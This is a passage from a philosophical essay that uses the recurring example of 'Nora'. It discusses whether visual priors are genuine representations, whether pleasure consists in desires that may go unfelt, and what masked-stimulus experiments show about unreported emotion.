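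Someone could reply that people do have contradictory beliefs, as when Nora says that her kitchen bin is on the right but carries her teabags to the left. But she can correct that mistake by paying attention. No amount of attention makes the lines look equal to her, and nobody would call her irrational for seeing them as unequal. She may be tempted to believe that one line is longer, but she can resist the temptation completely.

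The illusion also suggests that the process that produces the appearance can't use Nora's knowledge. This is a problem for the idea that seeing draws on everything we believe, but not for Helmholtz, who thought that unconscious inferences persist even when we know better. The illusion is little help in deciding whether the process involves inference at all. A process that can't use Nora's measurements might still rely on stored assumptions about lines and corners, or it might simply respond to fins in a certain way.

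A similar point applies to the assumption that light comes from above. If Nora believed this in the ordinary way, the belief would combine with whatever she wanted, so she could use it to decide where to hang a picture or how to light a photograph. But if her visual system contains such an assumption, it affects what she does only by affecting how things look to her.

### Does the brain infer, or only behave as if it did?

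Realists such as Rescorla think that when one of these models explains our perception well, we have good reason to believe that the brain contains priors and posteriors roughly like those in the model. Instrumentalists think that the models are useful for predicting what people will see, but that we have no reason to think anything in the brain corresponds to their parts. Orlandi makes the point that a system can act as if it is reasoning when it is not.

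Orlandi accepts that how things look to us represents the world, but denies that the earlier stages of vision do. On this view, a state represents something only if it can be wrong, can guide what we do, and has some independence from what is present. A map meets these conditions, but an immune cell that responds to damaged skin does not, because it merely reacts to what is there. Orlandi thinks a prior is only a bias in how the visual system responds, not a stored assumption, much as a bicycle can pull to the left without representing anything about the road.

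To support this, Orlandi cites studies of large numbers of images of natural scenes. A grey patch looks darker on a light background than on a dark one, even when both patches send the same amount of light to the eye. In natural scenes, bright surroundings usually go with bright patches, so if the patch on the light background is no brighter than the other, it has probably reflected less of the light that fell on it. Orlandi argues that we see the patches as we do because of these regularities, not because we know about them. But regularities in the world can't affect how Nora sees unless evolution or experience has left some trace of them in her. Orlandi can call this trace a bias, but whether it is only a bias is the point in dispute.

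Orlandi also asks why the visual system would consider only bumps and dents when infinitely many scenes could have produced the image. If the image can narrow infinitely many hypotheses to two, perhaps it can narrow them to one, making priors unnecessary. This exposes a gap in many Bayesian explanations. But the image can rule out a bowl of fruit without ruling out dents. If bumps and dents would produce exactly the same image, something other than the image must favour bumps.

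Ned Block gives a different reason for doubt, suggesting that evolution may have given us vision that fits Bayes' rule without representing any probabilities. His example is an experiment in which Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, which was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. Under decision theory, this is the right choice for someone who avoids risk in good times and takes it in bad times, but a plant has no nervous system and presumably represents no probabilities.

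Rescorla replies that the plants show only sensitivity to how nutrients vary. Nobody has produced a model that gives a pea plant a prior and a likelihood and predicts its growth in many conditions. This is a fair point about the plants, but Block needs only that we might be like them in this respect. To assess that possibility, we have to look for cases where realists and their opponents would make different predictions.

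Rescorla describes one such case, from a study by Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues. People moved through a virtual landscape to a target, using the apparent flow of the ground past them to judge how far they had gone. They tended to go too far. One explanation is that they had a prior in favour of slow speeds, so they underestimated how fast they were going. Another is that their memory of the distance they had covered leaked away. Making the flow harder to see should increase the influence of a prior but leave a leak unchanged. When the experimenters did this, people overshot by more, as the first explanation predicts.

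This counts against one rival, but a fixed bias that grows stronger when the evidence is poor might explain the result equally well. Rescorla's better evidence is that priors seem to change. Petzschner and Glasauer asked people to travel a distance in virtual reality and then reproduce it. Their estimates drifted towards the average of the distances in that session, even though they received no feedback once a few practice trials were over. Adams, Graf and Ernst gave people evidence that light was coming from an unusual direction, and this changed how they perceived both the shapes of objects and the lightness of surfaces. A single adjustable assumption about light would explain both changes, whereas two separate biases would have to change together.

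Block answers that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change in that prior. Rescorla grants this is possible but says nobody has turned it into a model that explains the data as well as Bayesian models do. He adds that training by reward, which can teach a system to imitate Bayesian inference, doesn't easily explain what people learn without feedback. But a simple running average of recent distances might explain the drift in Petzschner and Glasauer's experiment. To count as a prior, the average should pull people's estimates more strongly when their evidence is worse.

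Other philosophers are less impressed by the models' success. *Being Realist about Bayes and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* argues that they are no simpler or more unifying than the alternatives, and that it is contentious whether the evidence favours them overall. Modellers also risk choosing priors to fit the results. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, but a prior that larger things are heavier seems to predict the opposite. Peters and colleagues found a Bayesian model that explains the effect by estimating relative densities. Such a model may be correct, but it would be stronger evidence for realism if it also predicted something we didn't already know.

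Studies of the brain could provide better evidence. One proposal is that the pattern of firing across many neurons encodes the average and spread of a probability distribution. Another is that fluctuations in neural activity act as samples from the distribution, so that more probable values occur more often. Rescorla says that no theory of this kind is yet well confirmed, but his realism doesn't depend on any one of them. Williams and Drayson argue that whether a model describes neural mechanisms is a separate question from whether we should be realists about it.

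Still, some findings would be hard for instrumentalists to explain. Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of activity that persisted in the dark, shifted as people got used to light from a new direction, and had most influence when the image was least clear, and that changing this pattern altered how people saw both shape and lightness. The pattern would be wrong when the light came from somewhere else, would affect what people did, and wouldn't depend on what was in front of them, so it would seem to meet Orlandi's own conditions for representing something. If researchers instead found a separate fixed adjustment for each task, "bias" would be the better word. Even the first discovery wouldn't show that people *believe* that light comes from a certain direction, unless they could also use this information when deciding where to hang a picture.

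## Is pleasure made of desires that need not be felt?

Unfelt pleasure seems harder to imagine than almost any other unfelt mental state. Nora can want tea without feeling anything, but it sounds odd to say that she enjoyed her tea and felt nothing. Yet many philosophers think that a sensation is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it, not because of how it feels. If they are right, and people can want things without feeling that they do, then Nora might not feel the desire that makes her tea pleasant.

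### The search for a common feeling

*An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* discusses what pleasant experiences have in common, using the examples of eating chocolate, listening to eighties pop, watching a sunset and having a back massage. According to the felt-quality theory, each is pleasant because of how it feels. In one version of the theory, pleasure is a separate feeling that the chocolate or the music causes. In another, it is a "hedonic tone" that different experiences have in different ways, much as red and blue are different ways of being coloured.

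Critics of the felt-quality theory say they can't find a feeling that all pleasures share. Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality common to all his pleasures and found only that each seemed desirable. Derek Parfit compared satisfying a strong thirst, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and thought that these had no distinctive quality in common. The argument, as Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg (2025) set it out in *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism*, is that if the theory is true, all pleasures share a felt quality, and that because they don't, the theory is false.

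Its defenders can reply that pleasures do have a common quality. People are often bad at describing their own experience, so they could miss a subtle shared feeling. Or perhaps the common quality is simply that they all feel good. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg also mention brain imaging, in which food, sex, drugs, friends and music produce similar activity in overlapping regions. But the imaging doesn't settle the question, because we would expect some overlap whether pleasures share a feeling or a relation to desire.

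Pleasant and unpleasant sensations also seem to be opposites, but it is hard to see how two feelings could be. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, points out that middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo sound different but are not opposites. The opposition is easy to explain if a pleasant sensation is one we want to have and an unpleasant sensation is one we want not to have.

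### Wanting the sensation one is having

Philosophers call theories of this kind "attitudinal", because they explain pleasure by a favourable attitude towards a sensation. The simplest version is that a sensation is pleasant if the person feeling it wants it. But someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working, and the sting is still unpleasant. Heathwood therefore requires the desire to be "intrinsic", meaning that the person wants the sensation for its own sake.

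The desire must also exist at the same time as the sensation. A man may long for the sugary cereal he loved as a child, but stop wanting it when he tastes it and finds it far too sweet. Wanting a kind of sensation while having one of that kind still isn't enough. Suppose a woman wishes she could smell roses, not realising that she already is. Heathwood thinks she gets no pleasure from the smell, because her desire isn't about the particular smell she is having.

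His final analysis is that a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject wants, at that time, that very sensation to be occurring, and wants this for its own sake. (Philosophers call a desire about a particular thing "de re".) A sensation is unpleasant if its subject wants it, in the same way, not to be occurring. He says "unpleasant" rather than "painful" because some sensations we want to be rid of, such as a mild itch, don't hurt.

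Most people would probably say they want the taste of a peach because it is pleasant, but on this theory it is pleasant because they want it. Heathwood accepts this counterintuitive consequence. He says we may want a peach beforehand because we expect its taste to be pleasant, but this only means that we expect to want the taste once we have it. He thinks the alternative is to treat pleasantness as a basic property that nobody can explain. That is a good reason to accept the consequence only if the search for a feeling common to all pleasures has failed.

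Feldman (2018), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Pains*, also favours an attitudinal theory. As Fanciullo explains in *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, the basic attitude in Feldman's version is being pleased that something is so. A warm shower is a sensory pleasure for Nora if she feels the warmth and is pleased that she is feeling it. Heathwood further analyses this attitude as wanting something to be so while believing that it is.

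Critics object that these theories leave out how pleasure feels. Someone might be pleased to read that fewer children are dying of malaria, yet have no warm glow and feel no happier. Feldman and Heathwood can reply that a *sensory* pleasure also involves a sensation, so there is always something to feel. But if the attitude has no feeling of its own, then on both theories the sensation would feel the same without it.

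The argument that pleasures share no feeling also gives attitudinal theorists a reason to say that the attitude often goes unfelt. If Nora felt herself wanting whatever she enjoyed, and this feeling were always much the same, her pleasures would share a feeling and the argument against the felt-quality theory would fail. So either wanting a peach feels different from wanting a massage to go on, or people often enjoy things without feeling the desire that makes them pleasant. Heathwood allows that someone could get pleasure without knowing it, because she might not know about her desire.

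Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg call such unconscious desires speculation until someone produces evidence of them. They add that cheerful moods often don't seem to be about anything, whereas an attitude must be about something. Heathwood can reply that the desire is about the feeling of cheerfulness, so the mood doesn't have to be about anything. But some meditators report bliss in a state that seems to contain almost nothing else. They are unlikely to notice any desire to be feeling blissful, so an attitudinal theorist would probably have to say that they have one without noticing it. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg are right to ask for evidence, but a felt-quality theorist who believes that all pleasures share a feeling most people can't find needs evidence too.

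### The refrigerator and the lost sense of smell

In *Unknown pleasures*, Bramble (2020) defends an objection to attitudinal theories that he first raised in 2013. Its first premise is that people can have pleasures and pains they are entirely unaware of at the time. Its second is that if this is possible, attitudinal theories are false, because nobody can want a particular sensation to occur, or to stop, if she has no idea she is having it.

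One of his cases comes from Daniel Haybron. Suppose Nora is working and has long since stopped noticing her refrigerator's whine. When the compressor stops, she is struck by a "sudden, glorious silence" and realises that the noise had been spoiling her experience all along. The other case is a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost his sense of smell after a head injury. He had never thought much about smell, but without it his world seemed far poorer. He described the smells of people, books and the city as "a rich unconscious background to everything else".

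"Unconscious" here means unnoticed, and perhaps unreportable, but still felt. Bramble thinks these pleasures and pains are part of what it is like to be the person who has them. If the cases work, they show that people can overlook their pleasures, as they can overlook a dry mouth, but not that a pleasure can exist without any feeling.

In *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, Heathwood (2018) agrees that the noise was unpleasant all along, but argues that Nora was weakly aware of it. She didn't confidently believe that she was hearing it, and perhaps wouldn't have believed it even if she had stopped to listen. But she would notice if it ended, and she did. Heathwood thinks that noticing a change in one's experience requires some awareness of how it was before. He doubts that anyone has sensations of which they are *strongly* unaware, meaning that they wouldn't notice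 even when the sensations stopped.

Noticing that a noise has stopped is a sign of having been weakly aware of it, but not a requirement. Heathwood imagines a person whose consciousness depends on a machine that whines while it runs. If the machine failed, she would lose consciousness and so wouldn't notice the silence, though she might have been as aware of the whine as Nora was.

He then argues that weak awareness is enough for an attitude. If the noise was spoiling Nora's experience, it was bothering her. To be bothered by something is to mind it, and minding is an attitude. Bramble replies that a noise can spoil an experience simply by being unpleasant, without bothering anyone. That reply makes sense only if a sensation can be unpleasant without anyone minding it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

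Bramble's better reply is that Nora may first have become aware of the noise as it ended. Someone can walk into a café and notice her favourite song only because it is fading out. Something in Nora must have registered the noise, or its ending would have made no difference to her. But her visual system can register a shift in a pattern of dots without her being aware of it, and her hearing may work similarly.

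Bramble also describes cases in which nothing stops. In one, taken from Eric Schwitzgebel, a husband sincerely denies being angry about having to wash the dishes, but his wife can see the anger in his face. Bramble takes this as some evidence that the husband has an unpleasant feeling he can't find by looking inward. Heathwood could answer that the husband would notice if his anger lifted, or that his face shows anger he doesn't feel.

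Bramble adds that we probably have hundreds or thousands of faint pleasures at any moment, from the rustle of leaves, the depth and colour of what we see, and a breeze on the cheek. He doesn't believe that we are aware of each sensation and have an attitude towards it. How serious this objection is depends on what a desire is. A thousand desires would demand a lot of the mind if each required its own inner sentence, but much less if wanting a sensation is only a disposition, just as Nora can believe countless things about her kitchen without thinking of any of them. Heathwood doesn't define "desire", so he doesn't tell us which view is right. Bramble gives little evidence that a breeze nobody notices is pleasant rather than neutral.

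An attitudinal theorist could instead say that a sensation is pleasant when the person having it *would* want it if she were aware of it. Bramble objects that some hazy pleasures, such as those of being spaced out on a drug, might vanish as soon as the person examined them. We could then never ask whether she would want that same sensation if she were fully aware of it.

### Was the noise unpleasant before it stopped?

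Feldman denies that Nora's experience was unpleasant while she was working. Bramble and Fanciullo report that he divides the case into three phases. At first the refrigerator causes vibrations in her ears, but the sound isn't part of her conscious experience. Then the compressor slows down, and the change in the sound catches her attention, so she hears the noise and dislikes it. Finally the noise is gone, and she may be glad of it. On this account, she never has an unpleasant sensation without being aware of it.

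Feldman also thinks that if Nora had been entirely unaware of a sensation, its ending couldn't have changed how things seemed to her. But he says a change in the sound can catch her attention even when the sound itself had not, so it is unclear why the ending of an unnoticed sensation couldn't do the same.

Bramble and Fanciullo object that in Haybron's case Nora notices the silence and not the fading noise. Her relief also needs explaining, since people usually feel relief when something unpleasant ends. Feldman could say that the noise was unpleasant for a second or two as it faded, but that seems too short to make the silence glorious. In Haybron's version, the listener also discovers that she has a painful headache. The headache suggests that the noise had been affecting her for some time, but vibrations she didn't feel might also have caused it.

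In a different argument, Feldman imagines a life full of supposedly pleasant smells that the person never notices, with no other pleasures or pains. The person would hardly be impressed if someone told him that his life had been excellent. Feldman concludes that unnoticed smells are not real pleasures.

Bramble replies that the smells might do the person a little good, and that his life seems poor because it lacks every other kind of pleasure. He also points out that Feldman had earlier accepted that some pleasures, such as those people take in unworthy things, are worth nothing. If Feldman was right, the unnoticed smells could be pleasures and still do the person no good. This seems to answer the argument decisively, though it gives no reason to think the smells *are* pleasures.

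### Desires that their owner cannot discover

In *Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure and De Re Desires*, Ventham (2021) regards this dispute as a stalemate. She argues that a person could have unconscious, even unknowable, desires about a particular sensation, and that such desires are the best defence of attitudinal theories. On this view, Nora could want that very sensation to stop without knowing that she was having it. The theory would then survive even if Heathwood were wrong about weak awareness.

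Earlier arguments for unconscious desires suggest what would count as evidence for this. Suppose that while the refrigerator whines, Nora turns up the radio, moves to the far end of the table and shuts the kitchen door, giving a different excuse each time. An unconscious desire to escape the noise would explain all three actions. But the actions would be evidence of a desire about the *noise*, and the theory requires a desire about her *sensation* of the noise. If she did nothing unusual, the only reason to believe in the desire would be that the theory requires it. Hume's critics made the same complaint about calm passions.

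Kinakin (2026) makes this defence harder by arguing, in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, that desire theories are plausible only if people are directly aware of their own sensations. When someone enjoys ice cream with honey, a desire theory explains her pleasure by saying that she is experiencing what she wants. It would be much less plausible to say that her pleasure consists in merely believing that she has it. If Kinakin is right, an unconscious desire could still make a sensation pleasant, but only if the person were aware of the sensation.

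Kinakin mainly argues against combining a desire theory with the view that how an experience feels depends entirely on what it represents. On that view, when we try to attend to our experience of honey, we find only the honey's sweetness. So we are never directly aware of the experience itself, and can't want it in the way the desire theory requires. An attitudinal theorist can avoid this problem by giving up that view of experience.

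### A disposition to be annoyed

Fanciullo agrees with Feldman that Nora had no unpleasant sensation while she was working, but gives a better explanation of her relief. He distinguishes positive desires from aversions. Someone with a positive desire for a good meal is delighted to get it and disappointed if she doesn't. Someone who is averse to missing her flight is relieved when she seems to have caught it and anxious when she seems about to miss it.

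On his account, a sensation is unpleasant when someone notices that she is having it and is averse to it. Relief is the pleasure of noticing that something she is averse to is absent. Because Nora is averse to the whine, she can feel relieved when it stops, even if it wasn't unpleasant a moment earlier.

Until the whine stops, her state is only "dispositionally" unpleasant, meaning she would be annoyed if she thought about the noise. Fanciullo compares this to stress. A person with a large project due tomorrow may become so absorbed in it that she forgets her worries. She is still stressed, because she will feel terrible when she remembers them, but nothing in her experience is unpleasant while she is absorbed. Similarly, Sacks's patient had not been constantly enjoying smells. His world seemed poorer because he was disappointed whenever he noticed he couldn't smell, and because he would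 miss many future pleasures.

This explains the cases without hidden feelings, but it requires a belief that the person may not have. Fanciullo says that a state is dispositionally unpleasant when a person is averse to something and *believes* she is getting it, though she isn't thinking about it. In Haybron's case, the listener had no idea that the noise was occurring. Perhaps Nora still has a standing belief that her refrigerator is noisy, but a visitor who had never noticed the noise would have no such belief, and she might be just as relieved when it stopped.

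Fanciullo could drop the requirement and say only that the visitor would be annoyed if she noticed, but this seems to undermine his explanation of why Nora seems worse off than a patient under anaesthetic. He says the patient has no disposition to feel pain. If a disposition to feel something only means that you would feel it if you became aware of what was happening, the patient seems to have that disposition too.

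The case of smell could be harder still. Imagine a man who loses his sense of smell without realising it and finds life flat for a month before he works out why. He can't have been disappointed about a loss he didn't know about. Fanciullo would have to say that the man went without the moments when a smell would have caught his attention, while Bramble could say that he also went without a steady background pleasure. These explanations would be hard to tell apart, since the man's memory is a poor guide to pleasures he never noticed.

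### Explaining desire by pleasure

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers summarises part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions* and argues that desire theorists have the explanation backwards. He doubts that people can desire what they know they already have. He also argues that pleasure can't be a desire for an experience to continue, because someone who enjoys finishing a tedious job rarely wants to continue it or start another.

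Heathwood's theory avoids the problem about the tedious job because it doesn't require a desire for the sensation to continue. Heathwood also argues that people can want what they already have. He imagines a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. When someone suggests that he would prefer it in the garage, the man says he wants it right where it is, because the rain will clean it. This use of "want" sounds natural. Even if it were the wrong word, people clearly favour some things they already have, and favouring is all that Heathwood means by desire.

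Carruthers's own theory is that pleasure represents how valuable something is to the organism, much as a sensation of heat can represent how hot something is. When we consider doing something, we imagine the outcome, and the brain's evaluative systems respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how we represent the outcome, and on his view, desiring something is representing it in a way that includes pleasure.

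If desiring something means representing it as good, a desire can be mistaken. When Nora wants a third slice of cake, she represents eating it as good for her, and she may be wrong. Carruthers therefore denies that desires have the direction of fit philosophers usually give them. He assigns that direction to the intention formed by weighing desires, and to an automatic urge to act that often accompanies a desire.

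Carruthers thinks that pleasure has a subtle feeling when it is conscious, but that it can also be unconscious. His example is the signals the gut sends to structures deep in the brain when it detects sugar and fat. These signals act as rewards, although the person doesn't feel them as pleasure. This is supposed to be a case with no feeling at all, unlike the whining refrigerator.

It is hard to say whether such a signal is a pleasure. A felt-quality theorist will call it a cause of preferences that involves no pleasure. Timothy Schroeder, who identifies desires by their role in reward-based learning, could treat it as part of an unfelt desire. Carruthers needs evidence that the signals do what conscious pleasure does, such as shape choices in the same way. Experiments on liking that people don't report bear more directly on this question.

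Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, also explains desire by pleasure, but he takes pleasure to be a feeling. On his theory, to desire something is to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence, or to be disposed to feel either. Galen Strawson's version concerned how a person would feel if she believed that her desire was satisfied. Smithies imagines a woman who wants to watch an obscure sport only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance, and loses interest as soon as she believes that she will. She wouldn't be pleased to hear that it was on television, but she enjoys imagining it, so Smithies's theory, unlike Strawson's, correctly implies that she wants to watch it.

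The theory explains simply how people know what they want. To find out whether she wants another glass of wine, Nora can imagine drinking it and see how she feels. The theory also deals well with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he has no interest in hearing anything. The crude action-based theory implies that he wants the radios to be on. Smithies can say that he doesn't, because the thought of them being on gives him no pleasure.

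Smithies objects to Heathwood with the case of Barbara, a depressed woman who wants to be watching a game and knows that she is watching it, but feels no pleasure. But Barbara wants to keep watching only because she hopes to start enjoying the game, and Heathwood's analysis counts only intrinsic desires. Smithies would need a case in which she wanted to watch the game for its own sake. Such objections often appeal to depression, and Ventham argues in *Reflective Blindness, Depression and Unpleasant Experiences* that they fail.

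Smithies's theory has its own problems. A man who trudges through the heat to buy beer may take no pleasure in the thought of the walk. Smithies reasonably says that either the man is pleased to be making progress towards the beer, or he doesn't want to walk and does so because he wants the beer. But someone might do her duty without taking any pleasure in the thought of it, and Smithies concludes that she acts without a desire. He therefore rejects the claim that every action needs a desire, which is a large part of the belief-desire model. On his view, the student who stays in to revise might be acting on a judgement alone.

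Experiments on rats seem to count against desire theories of pleasure. When Kent Berridge raised dopamine in rats' brains, they ran faster towards sugary food but did not show more signs of enjoying it. Rats with too little dopamine still seem to enjoy tastes, but make so little effort to eat that they can starve. Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg conclude that pleasure and desire are separate states. Smithies replies that the experiments separate pleasure from *motivation*, which he distinguishes from desire. Heathwood could say something similar, since a rat might favour a taste while experiencing it without being moved to seek it out. These replies are consistent, but they make it harder to infer an animal's desires from its behaviour.

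### Which theories need unfelt states

Ventham's view requires unconscious desires. Heathwood's requires at least desires that people don't notice, and if he wants to avoid positing a feeling common to all pleasures, he has good reason to say that some desires are unfelt. Neither view requires unfelt pleasures, because on an attitudinal theory there is no sensory pleasure without a sensation. Fanciullo's view requires only idle aversions, which Nora can keep while absorbed in her work, just as she keeps her beliefs while asleep.

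Only Carruthers needs unfelt pleasures. Because he makes pleasure part of desire, he presumably has to accept unfelt desires too. Bramble needs neither, because the pleasures he describes are felt but overlooked. Feldman doesn't need either to explain the refrigerator example.

Smithies allows Nora to have a desire that she isn't feeling, as long as she would enjoy imagining its object. But he holds that an occurrent desire *is* a feeling of pleasure. The woman who eats while absorbed in her book isn't imagining her next bite, so on his theory she has at most a standing desire for it. He would have to say that either this standing desire or something other than desire guides her hand.

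The theories also differ on whether a creature that could never feel anything could have pleasures or desires. Smithies's and Strawson's theories imply that it could have no desires. Heathwood's implies that it would have no sensory pleasures, because it would have no sensations to favour, but that it might still want things. Carruthers could in principle allow it both pleasures and desires, provided that it had states that represented value and guided its choices as pleasure guides ours.

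## What do experiments show about beliefs and desires that people do not report?

Carruthers thinks some pleasures are unfelt, and Heathwood thinks we enjoy sensations because of desires we may not notice. Experiments could provide evidence for such states, but the experiments depend heavily on what people say. Someone who denies being aware of a picture or a feeling may have been aware of it but too cautious to say so. She may have forgotten it by the time anyone asked, or the question may have been too crude to detect her awareness.

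When people don't report a state, they may or may not have felt it. Some experiments show only that people can feel and report a state without knowing what caused it.

### How psychologists test for awareness

To show people something without their noticing, experimenters usually flash it on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and then "mask" it by showing something else in the same place. In a subjective test of awareness, experimenters ask people whether they saw the picture. In an objective test, people have to make a choice, for instance between two pictures, and they count as unaware only if they do no better than chance.

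The two tests can disagree, because people differ in how sure they need to be before they say they saw something. Suppose Nora says she saw a face on 84% of the trials that contain one and on 16% of the trials that don't. Her cautious guest says so on only 16% of the trials with a face and 0.13% of those without. Signal detection theory measures how well each of them can tell the two kinds of trial apart:

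d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often someone says yes when there is a face, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says yes when there is none. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1, 16% becomes about −1, and 0.13% becomes about −3. Nora's d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2, and her guest's is −1 − (−3), also 2. The guest denies seeing 84% of the faces but is just as sensitive to them as Nora is. If he had to say which of two flashes contained a face, he should be right about 92% of the time.

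Caution doesn't distort an objective test in this way, but the test may be too short. Someone with a 60% chance of picking the right picture on each question will get 8 or fewer of 16 questions right more than a quarter of the times she takes the test. If experimenters keep only the people who score at chance, they will keep some who could see the pictures. An objective test can also be too strict, since people might choose correctly because of something they perceived unconsciously.

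The choice of test matters most for claims about feeling. In *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012) give the example of someone at a party who realises a moment late that she has heard a remark in a nearby conversation, and who seems to have heard it consciously without noticing. Someone who denies seeing a faint picture may also have seen it consciously without noticing, so Shevrin and colleagues think that only a strict objective test can show that a picture was wholly unconscious.

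Results also depend on when people are asked what they saw. Lähteenmäki and colleagues (2015) had people rate, after every trial, how clearly they had seen a hidden picture. It affected how people sorted the next picture as pleasant or unpleasant only when they said they had at least partly recognised the hidden one. The researchers concluded that emotional processing requires awareness.

Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2025), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, challenged this conclusion. They flashed hidden angry and sad faces and asked people to sort visible faces by expression. When the hidden face lasted 40 milliseconds, people did better if the two expressions matched, even though most could not tell the hidden expressions apart. When people also had to rate each hidden face, the effect remained if the length of the flash varied, even on trials where they reported at most a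 glimpse, but disappeared if every flash lasted 40 milliseconds. Rating the faces slowed people's answers from about 650 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the effort of watching for the hidden face may have eliminated the effect.

This is good evidence that people can register an expression they can't identify. But registering that a face is angry isn't the same as disliking it or wanting to get away from it.

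Researchers have tried to agree on better methods. Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Studying unconscious processing*, offer ten recommendations and list nine issues that remain open. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, replies that deep disagreement would persist even if everyone followed them, because the field still has to settle its theoretical foundations. He seems right about at least one kind of case. If someone chooses correctly but insists that she saw nothing, a better experiment won't show whether to rely on her choices or her report.

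### Hidden smiles and a fruit drink

Most psychologists accept that people can fail to notice what caused an emotion. In *What is an unconscious emotion*, Berridge and Winkielman (2003) made the stronger claim that the emotional reaction itself can be unconscious, and called one such reaction unconscious "liking".

The best-known evidence comes from *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). In the paper's first experiment, 39 students rated how thirsty they were and then judged whether a series of neutral faces were male or female. Just before each neutral face, a happy, angry or neutral face appeared for 16 milliseconds. After eight of these trials, the students rated their mood and arousal and poured themselves a lemon-lime drink, in either order. They didn't know that the experimenters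 were weighing how much they poured and drank.

Thirsty students poured about 37 ml and drank 12 ml after angry faces, poured 58 ml and drank 29 ml after neutral ones, and poured 79 ml and drank 46 ml after happy ones. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty. Happy faces did not improve thirsty students' moods, which were if anything slightly worse (1.7 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 2.3 after angry faces), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

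These results come from only about 13 students for each kind of face. The amounts are estimates from a statistical model for someone much thirstier than average, not averages of separate groups. When the students later repeated the procedure with the opposite expression, the faces had no significant effect.

In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip and then rated the drink. Thirsty students who rated it immediately would pay 38 cents for a can after happy faces but only 10 cents after angry ones. Thirsty students also wanted about half a cup more to drink after happy faces and a sip or two more after angry ones. Their moods again didn't change, this time on a 20-item questionnaire.

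But the happy faces did not make the students rate the drink as more delicious. They made the students report wanting it more, so the second experiment doesn't show an unreported desire. It shows at most that people can report a desire without knowing that a hidden smile has strengthened it. Defenders of unconscious liking can reply that something must connect the smile to the desire, plausibly a positive reaction to the drink that the students didn't feel. This is possible, but the smile might also have affected the desire directly.

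### Were the faces really hidden?

Winkielman and colleagues tested whether students were aware of a hidden face by flashing it and then asking which of two visible faces it had been. They chose correctly 51.6% of the time in the first experiment and 54% in the second, and neither score differed significantly from chance.

Shevrin and colleagues point out that the two faces in this test always had the same expression and differed only in sex or ethnicity. So the test did not measure whether students could tell a happy face from an angry one, the difference that was supposed to affect their drinking. In an earlier study by Murphy and Zajonc, under conditions that were probably at least as strict, people made that distinction clearly better than chance. The students may therefore have consciously seen a faint smile or scowl without noticing it. Shevrin and colleagues add that nobody measured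 how thirsty the students felt just before they drank. The faces may have changed a felt appetite without changing the students' general mood.

Both criticisms seem correct. They don't show that the students felt anything, but they leave little reason to be confident that they didn't.

In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (2018), Winkielman and Gogolushko repeated the procedure with 50 students, using words as well as faces. Half of the students saw each face or word for 10 milliseconds, and half saw it for 200, which is long enough to be visible. Students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, about 34 ml versus 27 ml with the short flashes and 41 ml versus 32 ml with the long ones. Thirst strengthened the effect on drinking but not on pouring. Pleasant words did not make students drink more, and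 thirsty students drank less after them than after unpleasant words. The students' mood ratings didn't change.

A second experiment, with 48 students, used visible pictures of things such as dogs and guns. The students drank more after pleasant pictures than unpleasant ones, but this time thirst made no significant difference.

The follow-up makes the effect on drinking more credible, but it also suggests that hiding the faces may not matter. The length of the flash had no significant effect, and visible faces also changed how much people drank without changing their reported mood. A reaction to a visible face could still be unfelt, but the only evidence for an unfelt reaction is that people reported no change in mood, and a small experiment can easily miss a small change. Winkielman and Gogolushko say that any conclusion about unconscious emotion here is tentative.

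Earlier work in this area is weaker than its reputation suggests. Murphy and Zajonc (1993) reported that people liked unfamiliar Chinese characters more after a hidden smile than after a hidden scowl. *Unconscious Emotions Mindless Citations of Questionable Evidence* (2021), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, notes that only 16 people in the first experiment saw the hidden faces, and that all four comparisons only just reached statistical significance. That would be very unlikely if the researchers had reported everything they tried. Schimmack also failed to produce similar effects, and found smiles almost impossible to hide on a computer screen. His post is not peer-reviewed, but it gives good reasons not to rely on the original result.

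Shevrin and colleagues tried to do better by using hidden words that people could not detect at all. In two experiments with about 55 people in total, pleasant or unpleasant words had no effect on how pleasant people felt. But people felt more powerful when the words switched from unpleasant to pleasant, and less powerful when the words switched the other way. Nobody had predicted this result, though it occurred in both experiments. Shevrin believed in unconscious emotion and his co-author Jaak Panksepp did not, and they concluded that both sides could claim support. The words might have caused an unfelt pleasure that made people feel powerful, or they might have caused the feeling of power without any pleasure. The experiments establish that something people couldn't have noticed changed how they felt, but they don't establish that people had a feeling they didn't feel.

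### Food that people do not see

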